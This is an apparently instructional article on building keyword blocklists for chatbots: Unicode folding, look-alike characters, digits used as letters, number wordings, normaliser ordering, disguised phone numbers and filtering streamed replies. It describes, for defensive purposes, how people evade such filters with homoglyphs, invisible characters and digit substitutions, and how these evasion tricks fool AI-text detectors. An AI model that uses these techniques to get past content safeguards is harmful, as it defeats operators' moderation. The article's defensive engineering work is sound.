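| café, cafe | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Straße, STRASSE | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| cafe, the same in bold mathematical letters | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| café, the same with a Cyrillic "с" | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
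| schon, schön | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| modem, modern | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

On these pairs, a filter that combined full folding, NFKC and accent removal would give the same results as collation at strength 1, including the false match between "schon" and "schön". Only the skeleton matches the Cyrillic "с" to the Latin "c", but it also falsely matches "modem" and "modern".

An operator can keep much of the benefit by using skeletons only for words that mix alphabets. In the Unicode Consortium's test for this, the program lists the scripts in which each character occurs, and a string is mixed if no script is common to all its characters. Digits and punctuation fit every script, so they don't make a word mixed. The filter would then catch "café" with a Cyrillic "с" and leave "modern" and "гора" alone. It would still miss a word like "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic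 letters. A few legitimate names, such as "Toys-Я-Us", would also go through the skeleton comparison, but the filter would block them only if they matched an entry on the list.

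## Abbreviations, spelled-out numbers and digits used as letters

Case folding, accent removal and skeletons replace a character the same way almost everywhere. "St." and "7" can't be replaced this way because their meaning depends on the surrounding text.

### One abbreviation for two words

Suppose an operator wants the entry "Saint Helena" to catch "St. Helena" and the entry "Baker Street" to catch "Baker St." A folding *k* could give "St." the same representative as both full words, but then

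*k*(Saint) = *k*(St.) = *k*(Street),

and the filter treats "Saint" and "Street" as the same word. The same argument ruled out a folding for the one-edit rule. It applies to every *k* that looks at one word at a time.

Hardly anyone writes "Street Helena", so this mistake would do little harm. Other abbreviations involve more common words. A filter that treats "No." as equal to "number", and ignores case and punctuation, will also treat the word "no" as equal to "number". If its list contains "Number 10", the British prime minister's office, it will block "We have no 10 pound notes."

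Software for street addresses avoids the problem by keeping several readings of the same text. libpostal, an open-source library, converts addresses to a standard form for comparison. Its dictionaries have lines such as "street|st|str", with the preferred word first. Rust Digger, a directory of program code, describes a separate file for ambiguous cases such as "E", which can mean "East" or be the full name of a street, as in "E Street". Apache Sedona, a program for geographic data, uses libpostal, and its documentation gives eight readings of "100 W 1st St", because "W" can stay or become "west", "1st" can stay or become "1", and "St" becomes either "saint" or "street".

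A filter could treat two strings as the same if they share at least one reading. "St." would then match both "Saint" and "Street", although those two wouldn't match each other. This rule is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, like the reader's equivalence for a word without context.

For a short blocklist, expanding the entries is easier. An operator who lists "Saint Helena" knows what "St." means in that name, and can add "St. Helena" and "St Helena" without making "Saint" match "Street" elsewhere. Fuzzy matching is no substitute, because "Saint" and "St" are three edits apart, which Mapzen's *Inside Libpostal* describes as too far for most spellcheckers.

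Both methods still block "I work on Baker St. Helena works from home." To avoid that, a program has to work out where the first sentence ends, which it can't do from the period after "St" alone.

Knowing the subject of a text makes abbreviations much easier to interpret. libpostal turns the Italian address "V XX Settembre, 20" into "via 20 settembre 20". It treats "XX" as a Roman numeral but "V" as "via" (street), because Italian addresses often begin with that word. A message to a chatbot could be about anything, so a filter can't rely on knowing the subject.

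### What a 7 stands for

The digit 7 stands for the word "seven" in "7 May", for "v" in *Se7en*, and for "t" in "1337", a spelling of "leet" (from "elite") that gamers use. The table shows the result of applying four fixed rules for 7 to each text. It assumes that the filter has already changed 1 to "l" and 3 to "e" in "1337".

| Rule for 7 | Se7en | 1337 | 7 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | Se7en | lee7 | 7 May |
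| Change it to "t" | Seten | leet | t May |
| Change it to "v" | Seven | leev | v May |
| Change it to "seven" | Sesevenen | leeseven | seven May |

If the list contains "Seven", "leet" and "seven May", no single rule for the digit 7 catches more than one of them. A folding that made 7 equal to both "t" and "v" would also make those letters equal to each other, so "test" would equal "vest".

Programmers use fixed rules anyway. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a system for detecting toxic messages in game chat that changes 7 to "t" and 1 to "i" before it analyzes the text. With that table, "Se7en" becomes "Seten" instead of "Seven", and "1337" becomes "ieet" instead of "leet". The table also turns 17 into "it" and 15 into "is". A trained model may learn to handle these errors, but a blocklist can't. If a racing company's rival put "Formula 1" on a blocklist that used the table and ignored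 case, the entry would become "formula i", and the filter would block "Is this the formula I need?"

Allowing several stand-ins for each letter helps somewhat. The Python package better_profanity, which masks swear words, does this, and Purlin's *Better Profanity* reproduces a version of its code. In that version, 1 can stand for "i" or "l", so an entry for "leet" would match "1337". An entry for "seven" would match 81 strings, because "s", "v" and each "e" have three permitted forms. "Se7en" isn't one of them, since 7 stands only for "t". The code also accepts "l" in place of "i", so an entry for "mail" would block "mall", but not the reverse.

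An older version of *better_profanity* stored all the variants of each word as separate entries. According to the package's PyPI page, 317 words became 106,992 entries, or about 338 per word, and took up more than 10 megabytes of memory. That is little memory for a modern computer, but the list has more than ten times as many entries as a Bedrock word list can hold. Even with all these variants, a word with one extra letter doesn't match.

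Operators have some reason to handle such spellings. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) found that users of the game platform Roblox turned to them, among other changes, after its filter masked their earlier messages.

A cautious filter can replace digits with letters only in words that already contain letters, much as it can reserve skeletons for words that mix alphabets. It then changes "Se7en" but not "7 May", "1776" or "Formula 1". It misses "1337" and needlessly changes "7th" and "MP3", but these changes cause a false block only if the result matches an entry.

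### How many ways to say 1776

A number can also be read aloud in more than one way. The library filing rule that put *1776* under S depended on reading it as "seventeen seventy-six". People say the year that way, but they usually describe a crowd of 1,776 people as "one thousand seven hundred seventy-six", and someone reading out a door code may say one digit at a time.

The table counts the common English forms, assuming the filter ignores case. "Seventy-six" can have a hyphen, a space or nothing in the middle, and a comma may follow "thousand".

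| Way of reading | Wordings | Number of wordings | Number of spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a year | seventeen seventy-six | 1 | 3 |
| In hundreds | seventeen hundred seventy-six, with or without "and" | 2 | 6 |
| In thousands | one (or "a") thousand seven hundred seventy-six, with or without "and" | 4 | 24 |
| Digit by digit | one seven seven six, one double seven six | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 9 | 35 |

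An operator who adds every spelling therefore needs 35 entries besides "1776", and a 10,000-entry list would have room for 277 such numbers. Some products don't accept the longer forms. Bedrock's web console allows three words per entry, so if a hyphenated word counts as one, only two of the nine wordings fit.

Regular expressions are more compact. Three of them cover all 35 spellings:

- `seventeen (hundred (and )?)?seventy[- ]?six`
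- `(one|a) thousand,? seven hundred (and )?seventy[- ]?six`
- `one (seven|double) seven six`

Both methods find the number inside larger ones. "Twenty-one thousand seven hundred seventy-six" is 21,776, but it ends with "one thousand seven hundred seventy-six", which is one of the 35 spellings. Whole-word matching doesn't help, because the hyphen before "one" counts as a word boundary.

The alternative is to convert every number in the message to digits and then search for "1776". The program converts the whole of the longer number to "21776", which doesn't match a whole-word search for "1776". This method also handles every other number on the list without new entries.

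Converting digits to words works less well for a filter than converting words to digits. The program would have to decide how to read each number, and a bare "1776" on a blocklist gives it no context. *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* (Zhang, Sproat and colleagues) gives the example of 123, which is read "one hundred twenty three" in "123 pages" but "one twenty three" in "123 King Ave". Converting to digits avoids that choice because many spoken forms lead to the same numeral.

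If an operator has blocked the year 1776, a converter that turns "It cost seventeen seventy-six" into "It cost 1776" causes a false block, since the phrase probably means $17.76. Once the filter has removed commas, it also can't distinguish the year from the number in "a crowd of 1,776 people."

### How speech software converts numbers

Speech software has needed such conversions for decades. A program that reads text aloud has to turn "10:30 a.m." into words, a step called text normalisation. Transcription software does the reverse, called inverse text normalisation, and writes "one hundred and twenty-three dollars" as "$123".

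*The Kestrel TTS text normalization system* (Ebden and Sproat, 2015) describes the system behind Google's synthetic speech. Kestrel divides the text into pieces and classifies them, and produces the spoken words in a later stage. NVIDIA's *Text Normalization* illustrates the same design with the sentence "The alarm goes off at 10:30 a.m." The first stage labels 10 as the hour, 30 as the minutes and "a.m." as a suffix, and the second writes "ten thirty a m".

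Both systems use weighted finite-state transducers. A finite-state transducer is a network of points joined by arrows. Each arrow reads a piece of the input and writes a piece of the output, so a path through the network converts one string to another. In a weighted transducer, each arrow also has a number called a weight, and the program chooses the path with the lowest total weight.

Zhang, Bakhturina and colleagues (2021), in *NeMo Inverse Text Normalization*, explain how NVIDIA's open-source tool converts "on may third we paid one hundred and twenty three dollars":

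1. A grammar labels "may third" as a date and "one hundred and twenty three dollars" as money, and converts the numbers inside them.
2. The program generates different orders for the labeled parts, because "dollars" comes after the number in speech but "$" comes before it in writing.
3. A second grammar removes the labels and writes "on may 3 we paid $123".

The costs settle which words belong together. "Twenty three" could be 23 or 20 followed by 3. Every grammar for a special class, such as numbers or dates, costs more than 1 and at most 2. One match therefore costs at most 2, while two matches always cost more:

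*w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2 ≥ *w*.

The program selects 23 because that reading needs one match instead of two. Similarly, a grammar that accepts years would parse "seventeen seventy six" as 1776, not as 17 and 76. This is usually right, but it fails for "In room seventeen seventy six people were waiting", which means 76 people in room 17. A filter that blocks 1776 would wrongly find a match there.

Zhang, Bakhturina and colleagues tested the tool on Wikipedia text from a Google dataset. The table shows how often its output was exactly right.

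| Type of text | Items in cleaned data | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 932 | 88.8% | 99.6% |
| Dates | 2,607 | 76.8% | 94.9% |
| Measurements | 127 | 26.0% | 96.1% |
| Money | 29 | 37.9% | 93.1% |
| Whole sentences | 6,955 | 65.6% | 73.7% |

The original data understated the tool's accuracy. Google had produced it by converting written text to spoken text, and the researchers used it in reverse. Because "1000" and "1,000" both become "one thousand", the tool could choose a correct form and still be marked wrong. Cleaning the data removed many of these cases. A filter that ignores commas treats the two forms as the same, so the 99.6% is the better guide for plain numbers.

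A package with high average accuracy can still make bad mistakes. The simpler package word2number got 98.5% of whole numbers right in the cleaned data, yet it converts "thirty million one hundred ninety thousand" to 30191190 instead of 30190000. Kestrel's reported accuracy of 99.9% should be read with more caution because Google used Kestrel to create the dataset, so the score mostly measures how closely Kestrel's output matches labels that Kestrel itself produced.

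Most of NeMo's errors come from missing context or rare cases. "Two pounds" can be a weight or a price, and "second" can be a position or a unit of time. A rule could look for "cost" nearby, but it would miss "I paid two pounds". The number of grammars grows quickly when programmers try to cover all such cases.

The rules also depend on the language and country. According to Cartesia's *Text normalization*, the manual for a commercial speech service, customers can choose Indian English conventions for dates and numbers. *THA* (2026) adapts NeMo's design to Khmer, which, like Thai, doesn't normally put spaces between words. The program labels a whole line at once, so it doesn't need a segmenter, but it must check word boundaries to avoid converting number words inside ordinary words, as if an English program changed "often" to "of10". Spelling variation remains an open problem.

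A chatbot's operator could use one of these tools with little effort, but the order of steps matters. If the filter first replaces digits with letters, thaulab's table turns "1776" into "itt6", and the filter can no longer find the number. The filter can avoid this by searching two copies of the message, one with numbers in standard form and one with digits replaced by letters.

### Phone numbers written to defeat a program

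*Character-Based Models for Adversarial Phone Number Extraction* (Chambers, Forman and colleagues, 2019) studies phone numbers that some online advertisers disguise so that programs can't extract them. Customers still have to be able to read the numbers, which limits how much the advertisers can disguise them. The researchers, from the US Naval Academy, wanted to help investigators find victims of sex trafficking by linking advertisements that share a phone number.

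The study describes six kinds of disguise: number words, words that sound like numbers, letters that resemble digits, look-alike characters from elsewhere in Unicode, distracting separators, and small puzzles such as sums. Many advertisements combine several. A rule for one kind often fails when another is present, because a digit may be part of a word that stands for a different digit.

The researchers started with 250,000 advertisements and set aside about 180,000 that contained only a single line with an ordinary phone number. They ran an established extractor, a large set of regular expressions, on the rest and kept the advertisements in which it found nothing. Volunteers then picked out about 200 that contained a disguised number. Students wrote about 200 more in an exercise that asked them to beat the extractor. This gave 390 examples, of which 250 formed the test set.

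The regular expressions got none of the test numbers right. A basic neural network trained on 100,000 artificial examples got all ten digits right in 40.3% of cases. The best network, which labeled each character as filler or with the digit it belonged to, got all ten right in 48.2%.

The result is zero because the researchers kept only numbers that the regular expressions had failed to extract. *An Entity Resolution approach to isolate instances of Human Trafficking online* (2015) reports that, on 1,000 randomly chosen advertisements, the same extractor found 99.5% of the phone numbers, and 99.8% of what it extracted was correct. Rules therefore work very well on ordinary text but can fail completely against the few people who write to evade them. The volunteers found about 200 disguised numbers, less than 0.1% of the original collection.

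Unfamiliar characters made the task harder. When the researchers replaced 10% of the characters with look-alikes that the networks hadn't seen in training, the best ordinary network got 22.1% of the numbers right. A network that took pictures of the characters as input, instead of their code points, got 33.3%. Unlike the Unicode confusables data, it could recognize a shape that no table listed.

Those tests used short snippets containing the number. In *Extracting Phone Numbers from Adversarial & Visually Corrupted Text*, Forman and Chambers moved on to full advertisements, where ages, heights and weights can mislead a program. Their best system usually found the right passage but got only 39.3% of the test numbers completely right.

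*Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) later reported a much higher figure, 98.9%, for a retrained network of a similar type. But its test data combined real advertisements with artificially disguised ones, so the result doesn't show how the network would do on numbers chosen because a program had failed on them.

A blocklist filter has a somewhat easier task than these extractors because it only has to check whether a message contains a listed number, not recover one it has never seen. But a few extra patterns are unlikely to do much to stop determined users from sharing a phone number.

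### Microsoft's two lists

In March 2024, a Microsoft engineer wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission about violent and sexual pictures from the company's AI image generator. Microsoft then began blocking prompts including "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), which cites a CNBC report. Stuff tried the phrases and confirmed the blocks in *Microsoft censors Copilot AI prompts* (2024).

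IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* (2024) reports that the generator also blocked the misspelling "pro choce". Someone at Microsoft may have typed it into a list, but a filter that allowed a one-letter difference from "pro choice" would also have caught it, so the misspelling alone doesn't show which method Microsoft used.

"Four twenty" is awkward to filter under any method because in digits it could be 420, 4:20, 4/20 or 4.20, depending on whether the writer means a number, a time, a date or a price. NeMo's preference for the longest match doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since each reading uses both words. An exact-match list needs all four forms, but it would then also block a request for a picture of a station clock at 4:20. Repeated mistakes like this could lose users access to the tool, since Microsoft also warned that it would block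 people for repeated violations.

In early 2026 Microsoft blocked the mocking nickname "Microslop" on the Discord server for its Copilot assistant, a chat room for people rather than a chatbot. Windows Latest's *Microsoft gets tired of Microslop, bans the word on its Discord* (2026) reports that users soon evaded the block by replacing the second "o" with a zero. A table that changed 0 to "o" in words containing letters would have caught that spelling.

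Microsoft went beyond adding the new variants to its list by hiding the message history and stopping some users from posting, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word 'Microslop' in its Copilot Discord server*. The company said that spammers had been flooding the server and that the word filters were temporary. By September, the filter was gone and people were using the nickname openly, according to TechRadar's *How many times do companies need to learn about the Streisand effect?*

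## Normalisers placed before the filter

A single word can contain a soft hyphen, a stray capital and a Cyrillic letter, and a filter that ignores only one of these differences will miss it. To handle all three, an operator can run a normaliser, a program that rewrites text into a standard form before the filter searches it. A typical one deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alikes, applies compatibility normalisation and converts capitals to lowercase. The order of these steps affects which words the filter finds.

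### Same steps, different results

Suppose a message contains "car ᴾark", with a decorative raised P (code point 7486). Lowercasing doesn't change this character, because Unicode gives it no lowercase form. The compatibility form NFKC turns it into an ordinary capital P.

| Order | After one step | After both steps | Matches "car park"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, then NFKC | car ᴾark | car Park | No |
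| NFKC, then lowercase | car Park | car park | Yes |

A programmer who lowercases first ends up with a normaliser that has a lowercasing step and still produces capitals.

A normaliser that lowercases text and replaces look-alike letters can miss names whichever step comes first. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) publish a table of 47 look-alikes that they made to test detectors of AI-written text. The table replaces the Cyrillic capital "Н" (code point 1053) with a Latin "H". If "Saint Helena" is written with the Cyrillic letter and the normaliser lowercases first, "Н" becomes "н" (1085), which doesn't look like an "h" and isn't in the table, so the filter misses the name. Applying the table first would fix this, but the table has only the small form of the Cyrillic "І" (1030), so "Iceland" written with that capital matches only if the normaliser lowercases first.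 Applying the table both before and after lowercasing catches both names.

The order of the steps can also change the result. NFKC maps the long "ſ" to "s", while the Unicode Consortium's look-alike table maps it to "f", so "Congreſs" becomes "Congress" if NFKC runs first and "Congrefs" if the table is applied first.

### What a second pass changes

If the lowercase-first normaliser processes its own output, "car Park" becomes "car park". A function *k* is idempotent if applying it again never changes the result:

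*k*(*k*(*s*)) = *k*(*s*) for every string *s*.

Lowercasing is idempotent, and so is NFKC, but doing one after the other isn't. Two idempotent steps *f* and *g* make an idempotent pair if their order never matters, that is, if *f*(*g*(*s*)) = *g*(*f*(*s*)). The two middle steps can then change places:

*f*(*g*(*f*(*g*(*s*)))) = *f*(*f*(*g*(*g*(*s*)))) = *f*(*g*(*s*)).

The raised P breaks this argument, since it gives a different result in each order.

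A normaliser that isn't idempotent can stop a blocklist entry from matching its own text. Suppose an operator copies "car ᴾark" from a web page onto the blocklist, and the software normalises the entry once, to "car Park". Messages pass through the same normaliser twice, once when they arrive and again in the filter, so "car ᴾark" in a message becomes "car park" and doesn't match the entry.

Shill and Nandi's cleaning steps have the same weakness because they apply the look-alike table before NFKC. The table doesn't contain the bold mathematical alpha, so on the first pass NFKC turns it into an ordinary Greek "α", and only a second pass turns that into "a". Putting NFKC first fixes this but can leave a letter and its accent as separate characters. If "café" ends in a Cyrillic "е" and a combining accent, the table replaces the "е" with a Latin "e" only after NFKC has run, so the two are never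 joined. Running NFKC both before and after the table handles both cases.

### Spotify's usernames

Spotify described a serious fault of this kind in 2013, in *Creative usernames and Spotify account hijacking*. Spotify stored each username both as typed and in a standard form that had to be unique, so that nobody could register "BigBird" if "bigbird" already existed. A user wrote on the support forum that he and a friend could take over other people's accounts. When the forum's manager challenged him to take over the manager's own account, it had a new playlist and a new password within minutes.

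Spotify got the standard form from a function in Twisted, a Python library. Given "bigbird" in raised capitals, the function returned "BIGBIRD" on the first pass and "bigbird" on the second. At registration the software ran it once, found that nobody had "BIGBIRD", and created the account. When the new user asked to reset the password, the software again ran the function once and emailed a link to that user. When the user followed the link, the software ran the function on "BIGBIRD" and changed the password for "bigbird", which belonged to someone else. (Spotify chose that name for the explanation, and the real "bigbird" was unharmed.)

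Spotify closed registration, then reopened it a few hours later for names already in standard form. The final fix was to run the function twice and reject any name that changed the second time.

The function followed a specification for Unicode 3.2, an old version without these raised letters. Under Python 2.4, the library raised an error when given a newer character. After an upgrade to Python 2.5, it accepted the character and returned the wrong result. A normaliser can therefore stop being idempotent without anyone editing it. After every upgrade, an operator would do well to run it on a large sample of messages, then on its own output, and look for differences.

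*PRECIS Framework* (Saint-Andre and Blanchet, 2017), an internet standard for comparing usernames, passwords and similar strings, puts case conversion before normalisation, partly to stay consistent with older standards. According to the standard, normalisation can still produce capitals, so running the steps a second time may change the text again. Software should therefore repeat the steps until the text stops changing, and reject the text if it is still changing after three extra passes. A registration form can easily ask for another name, but a chatbot that followed this rule would have to reject a message that may look normal.

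NFKC_Casefold, a ready-made mapping from the Unicode Consortium, is a better choice for a chatbot. It combines case folding with NFKC, deletes characters that are normally invisible, and is idempotent. It turns "car ᴾark" into "car park" in one pass. It doesn't replace look-alikes or remove spaces, so a programmer who adds those steps has to test the combination again.

### Normalise before checking

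A good normaliser doesn't help if the filter searches the text before the normaliser runs. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this error as "validate before canonicalize", meaning that a program checks whether data is acceptable before putting it into its standard form.

The entry's example is a program that should open files only in one folder. It checks that the path begins with the folder's name, and only then works out where the path leads. A path can begin with the right name and then point back out of the folder, so it passes the check but leads somewhere forbidden. The programmer can fix this by working out the destination first. MITRE also lists real cases, including a product that looked for forbidden symbols in web addresses before decoding the escapes that stood for them.

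*IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them*, a Java rule from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, rates the severity of validating a string before normalising it as high. *pyscg-0044*, from the Open Source Security Foundation, gives similar advice for Python. Its example of bad code calls a normalising function only after the search, to prepare text for the log. A reviewer who checked only whether the program normalises its input could easily approve this code.

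In a chatbot, the equivalent mistake is to search "car ᴾark" for "car park", find no match, and then apply NFKC before passing the text to the model.

Cleaning can also create the forbidden text. MITRE's *CWE-182* describes this fault and includes the real case of a web filter that deleted a forbidden tag from inside another copy of the same tag. Similarly, a filter that deletes "car park" from "car car parkpark" leaves "car park". Replacing the phrase with asterisks avoids this, because they keep the text on either side apart. In general, the filter should search the text after the last step that changes it.

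MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, because a second round can change the text again. In HTML, `&amp;` is the escape for "&". Decoding `&amp;amp;` once gives `&amp;`, and decoding it again gives "&". If the filter decodes once and a later program decodes again, the model receives text that the filter didn't check.

These rules work best when the next program has a standard form. A file system resolves each path to one location, so checking the resolved path is enough. A language model has no published standard form and can interpret "Se7en" or "seventeen seventy-six" without prior conversion, so a filter can miss both even if the operator follows the rules perfectly.

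### What the model receives

The operator also has to decide whether to send the normalised text to both the filter and the model, or only to the filter while the model receives the user's original message. The table compares the two designs for four messages.

| In the message | Model receives normalised text | Model receives the original |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Marco di Silva" | It becomes "marco di silva" | The capitals survive |
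| Python code | Collapsing spaces destroys the indentation, which is part of the program | The code survives |
| Code that fails because one letter is Cyrillic | The normaliser removes the error before the model can find it | The model can find the error |
| "Se7en", which a digit rule turns into "Seten" | The filter misses it, and the model may not recognize it | The filter misses it, and the model may well understand it |

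The first three rows favor sending the original. The third would be especially frustrating for a programmer, because the chatbot would receive corrected code and might report that nothing was wrong. Sending the original also protects the Persian joiners and superscripts that a normaliser can damage. The Unicode Consortium says programs typically store the original string next to the folded one.

The last row shows the advantage of sending normalised text to both the filter and the model. The model answers the same text that the filter checked, so a conversion error that hides a word from the filter may hide it from the model too. This doesn't help when the normaliser leaves a variant unchanged, as with "seventeen seventy-six", because the filter misses it and the model understands it under either design.

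For a general chatbot, sending the model the original text seems clearly better. Sending normalised text might suit a service that only tracks parcels, since its users have little need for code or unusual characters. An operator can also convert every message to NFC for both the filter and the model, then make more drastic changes only in the filter's copy. NFC only replaces strings with ones that Unicode treats as equivalent.

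In the second design, a filter that masks words finds the match in the normalised copy but has to mask the original. The positions may differ, for instance because folding has turned "ß" into "ss", so the normaliser has to record which original character each new one came from.

### Tests on detectors of AI-written text

Two 2026 studies measured how well normalisers work when placed before detectors that estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Invisible and look-alike characters disrupt both these detectors and keyword filters.

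Shill and Nandi tested nine AI-text detectors on two collections, RAID and DetectRL. From each they took 1,440 texts by people and 720 by AI, and altered them by, for example, inserting invisible characters, substituting look-alike characters or replacing words with synonyms. Earlier studies had mostly altered only the AI texts, but they altered the human ones as well because innocent people also paste text with odd characters. They set each detector to flag about 1% of unaltered human texts.

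Invisible characters made some AI-text detectors useless. One, which measures how predictable a text is, misclassified 98% of the altered human texts in RAID and all 1,440 in DetectRL as AI-written. The researchers then deleted the invisible characters, replaced look-alikes using their table of 47, and applied NFKC, which brought the detector's false positive rate on RAID back down to 1%.

| Change to the RAID texts | Restored exactly by cleaning |
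|---|---|
| Invisible characters inserted | 97% |
| Look-alikes substituted | 31% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 0% |

The remaining 3% in the first row differ only because NFKC also changed characters that were already in the original. The 31% is low because the table lacks the Cyrillic capital "І". A long text with one such letter counts as not restored, even if the table repaired everything else.

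The researchers also tried the Unicode Consortium's full look-alike table, using its 1,861 mappings to basic Latin characters.

| Collection | Table | Substituted characters repaired | Unaltered texts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 47 mappings | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| RAID | 1,861 mappings | 99.9% | 15.3% |
| DetectRL | 47 mappings | 61.8% | 0.8% |
| DetectRL | 1,861 mappings | 98.0% | 2.0% |

The short table does badly on DetectRL because the researchers built it for the substitutions in RAID. The full table repairs far more there, but it raised false accusations against unaltered human texts for four of the nine detectors, while the short table raised them for none. These seem to come from RAID, where the full table had almost nothing left to repair, so the study doesn't show that an operator must accept them to get from 61.8% to 98.0%.

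Comparing four detectors with none may also be unfair to the full table. The full-table version evidently collapsed repeated spaces too, since it repaired texts with extra spaces much better than the short table did. When the researchers added that step to the short table, false accusations rose for one detector. Comparing four detectors with one is probably fairer, and it still favors the short table.

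In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of AI-written text on about 1.5 million texts, half of them by people. They compared normalising the training data, the texts it later judged, both, and neither. They tested it on 672,000 RAID texts whose labels they couldn't see. The table shows the share of AI texts that the detector caught when set to flag 1% of human ones.

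| Training data | Original text at use | Normalised text at use |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | 79.48% | 94.52% |
| Original | 93.78% | 96.57% |

Normalising at use helped with both kinds of training and in two further comparisons with a more complicated detector. Nearly all the gain came from texts altered with look-alike or invisible characters. When trained on the original data, the detector caught 85.78% of AI texts with look-alikes and 73.80% of those with invisible characters. Normalising at use raised both figures to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered AI texts.

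Normalising the training data hurt because it removed useful examples. RAID contains many altered copies of the same text. Once the normaliser repaired them, they were identical to the original, and the software discarded them as duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 rows, only 1,223 remained, a loss of 35.4%. This left the detector with few examples of altered text to learn from.

The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence because Mady and colleagues trained each version once. When they trained one version three times with different random starting points, the results ranged over 10.68 percentage points. That range is larger than the gain from 93.78% to 96.57%, though smaller than the gain from 79.48% to 94.52%.

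### What carries over to keyword lists

Neither study tested a blocklist, and both used only English. The 97% figure applies most directly to blocklists because it describes the text rather than the detector. If cleaning restores every character, an exact-match filter will find whatever it would have found in the original. The 31% figure understates how well cleaning would work for a blocklist, which needs only the listed word restored. A missing mapping for one capital letter doesn't affect matching for the entry "car park". The 0% figure for synonyms also applies, since cleaning can't turn "parking lot" back into "car park".

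The detector results on false accusations don't directly apply to keyword filters. A detector scores the whole text, so small changes anywhere can affect the result, whereas a keyword filter blocks a message only if it finds a blocklist entry in it. The full table changed 15.3% of unaltered RAID texts, but a keyword filter would probably have blocked very few of those, depending on its blocklist.

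A keyword filter also avoids some of the harm if it converts both its list and the incoming text, as the skeleton procedure requires. The full table turns a look-alike capital "I" into a small "l", so a detector receives the misspelling "lceland". The filter's entry for "Iceland" would change in the same way, so the two would still match.

The finding about training data doesn't apply to the list, which should go through the same normaliser as the messages. But it suggests keeping the original messages in any log used to improve the filter. If the log contains only normalised text, the operator can't tell which variants people type.

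### How many blocked messages are harmless

Shill and Nandi let their detectors flag 1% of unaltered human texts, a rate that would be far too high for a chatbot. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains a forbidden request. A million messages then include 100 forbidden requests and 999,900 harmless messages, and a filter that blocks 1% of the harmless ones stops 9,999 of them. Even if it also catches all 100 forbidden requests, 99% of the messages it blocks are harmless.

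The next table applies the same calculation to a filter with three normalisers. The rates are invented for the example.

| Normaliser | Forbidden requests caught | False-block rate | Harmless messages blocked | Harmless share of all blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 | 0.01% | 100 | 62.5% |
| Cautious | 90 of 100 | 0.02% | 200 | 69.0% |
| Aggressive | 95 of 100 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 91.3% |

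The cautious normaliser catches 30 more requests and blocks 100 more harmless messages, or about three for each extra catch. The aggressive one catches five more requests than the cautious one and blocks another 800 harmless messages, or 160 for each extra catch. The false-block rate has risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which many tests would be too small to detect.

In general, let *p* be the share of messages that are forbidden, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the false-block rate. The harmless share of all blocked messages is

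*f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*).

When *p* is small and *f* is about equal to *cp*, about half the blocked messages are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is forbidden, even a filter that catches every forbidden request has to keep its false-block rate below about 0.01% for most of its blocks to be correct. If forbidden messages were more common, at one in 100, only about 9% of the messages blocked with the aggressive normaliser would be harmless.

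Confirming such a low rate takes many messages. If a filter blocks none of *n* randomly chosen harmless messages, the operator can be about 95% confident that its false-block rate is below 3/*n*. A test with no false blocks in 1,000 messages rules out only rates above about 0.3%, so the filter could still block up to about 3,000 of every million harmless messages. Ruling out rates above 0.01% takes about 30,000 messages with no false blocks.

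An operator can compare two normalisers by running both on the same real traffic, with the new one only reporting its matches, and reading the messages on which they disagree. At the rates in the table, replacing the cautious normaliser with the aggressive one would add about 805 matches per million messages. One person could read those in a day or two and then drop whichever step caused most of the false matches.

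## Filtering what the chatbot writes

People make typos in prompts, forget spaces and paste text from PDFs. A language model's replies usually have standard spelling and one space between words, so an exact-match list that misses many prompts can work fairly well on replies. Checking replies also catches listed terms that the prompt only describes. For example, the answer to "What do the British call a parking lot?" contains "car park", though the question doesn't.

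The model follows requests about format. If a user asks for the wording of a sign, the reply may contain "CAR PARK", and if the user asks for a file name, it may contain "car_park". An operator who tests a strict list only on ordinary replies won't notice that the list misses both.

Prompts and replies often need different rules. A shop may not mind customers mentioning a competitor, but it won't want its chatbot to recommend one. With AWS's word filter, the shop could only record the name in prompts but block it in replies. Microsoft lets Azure customers set the strictness of its classifiers separately for prompts and replies. Google Cloud's *Class BannedPhraseMatch (2.0.0)* describes a record of whether a banned phrase matched the user's query or the response. This record helps an operator trace a false block.

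Operators should also check the defaults. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the company's software for connecting applications to Bedrock's filters checks only the input unless the operator changes a setting.

### A phrase that arrives in two pieces

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and most chatbots stream the reply, displaying the text as the model produces it. A filter that checks each piece of streamed text separately can miss a phrase that starts in one piece and ends in the next. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) shows a greeting cut into pieces of at least three characters. The first two are "Hel" and "lo, ", and neither contains "Hello".

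By default, AWS applies its filters every 50 characters. A filter that checked each 50-character piece separately would miss "car park" whenever the phrase began in the last seven positions of a piece, or 14% of the time.

A filter that keeps its place in the Aho–Corasick tree from one piece to the next will find the phrase, but the user may already have seen "car par" by the time the filter reads the "k". To keep every part of a listed phrase off the screen, the filter has to hold back any text that could be the beginning of one.

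Suppose the list contains only "car park", the filter uses exact match, and the reply is "The car is in the car park."

| Text received so far | Text held back | Characters held back |
|---|---|---|
| The | None | 0 |
| The car | car | 3 |
| The car i | None | 0 |
| The car is in the car par | car par | 7 |
| The car is in the car park | The filter finds a match | |

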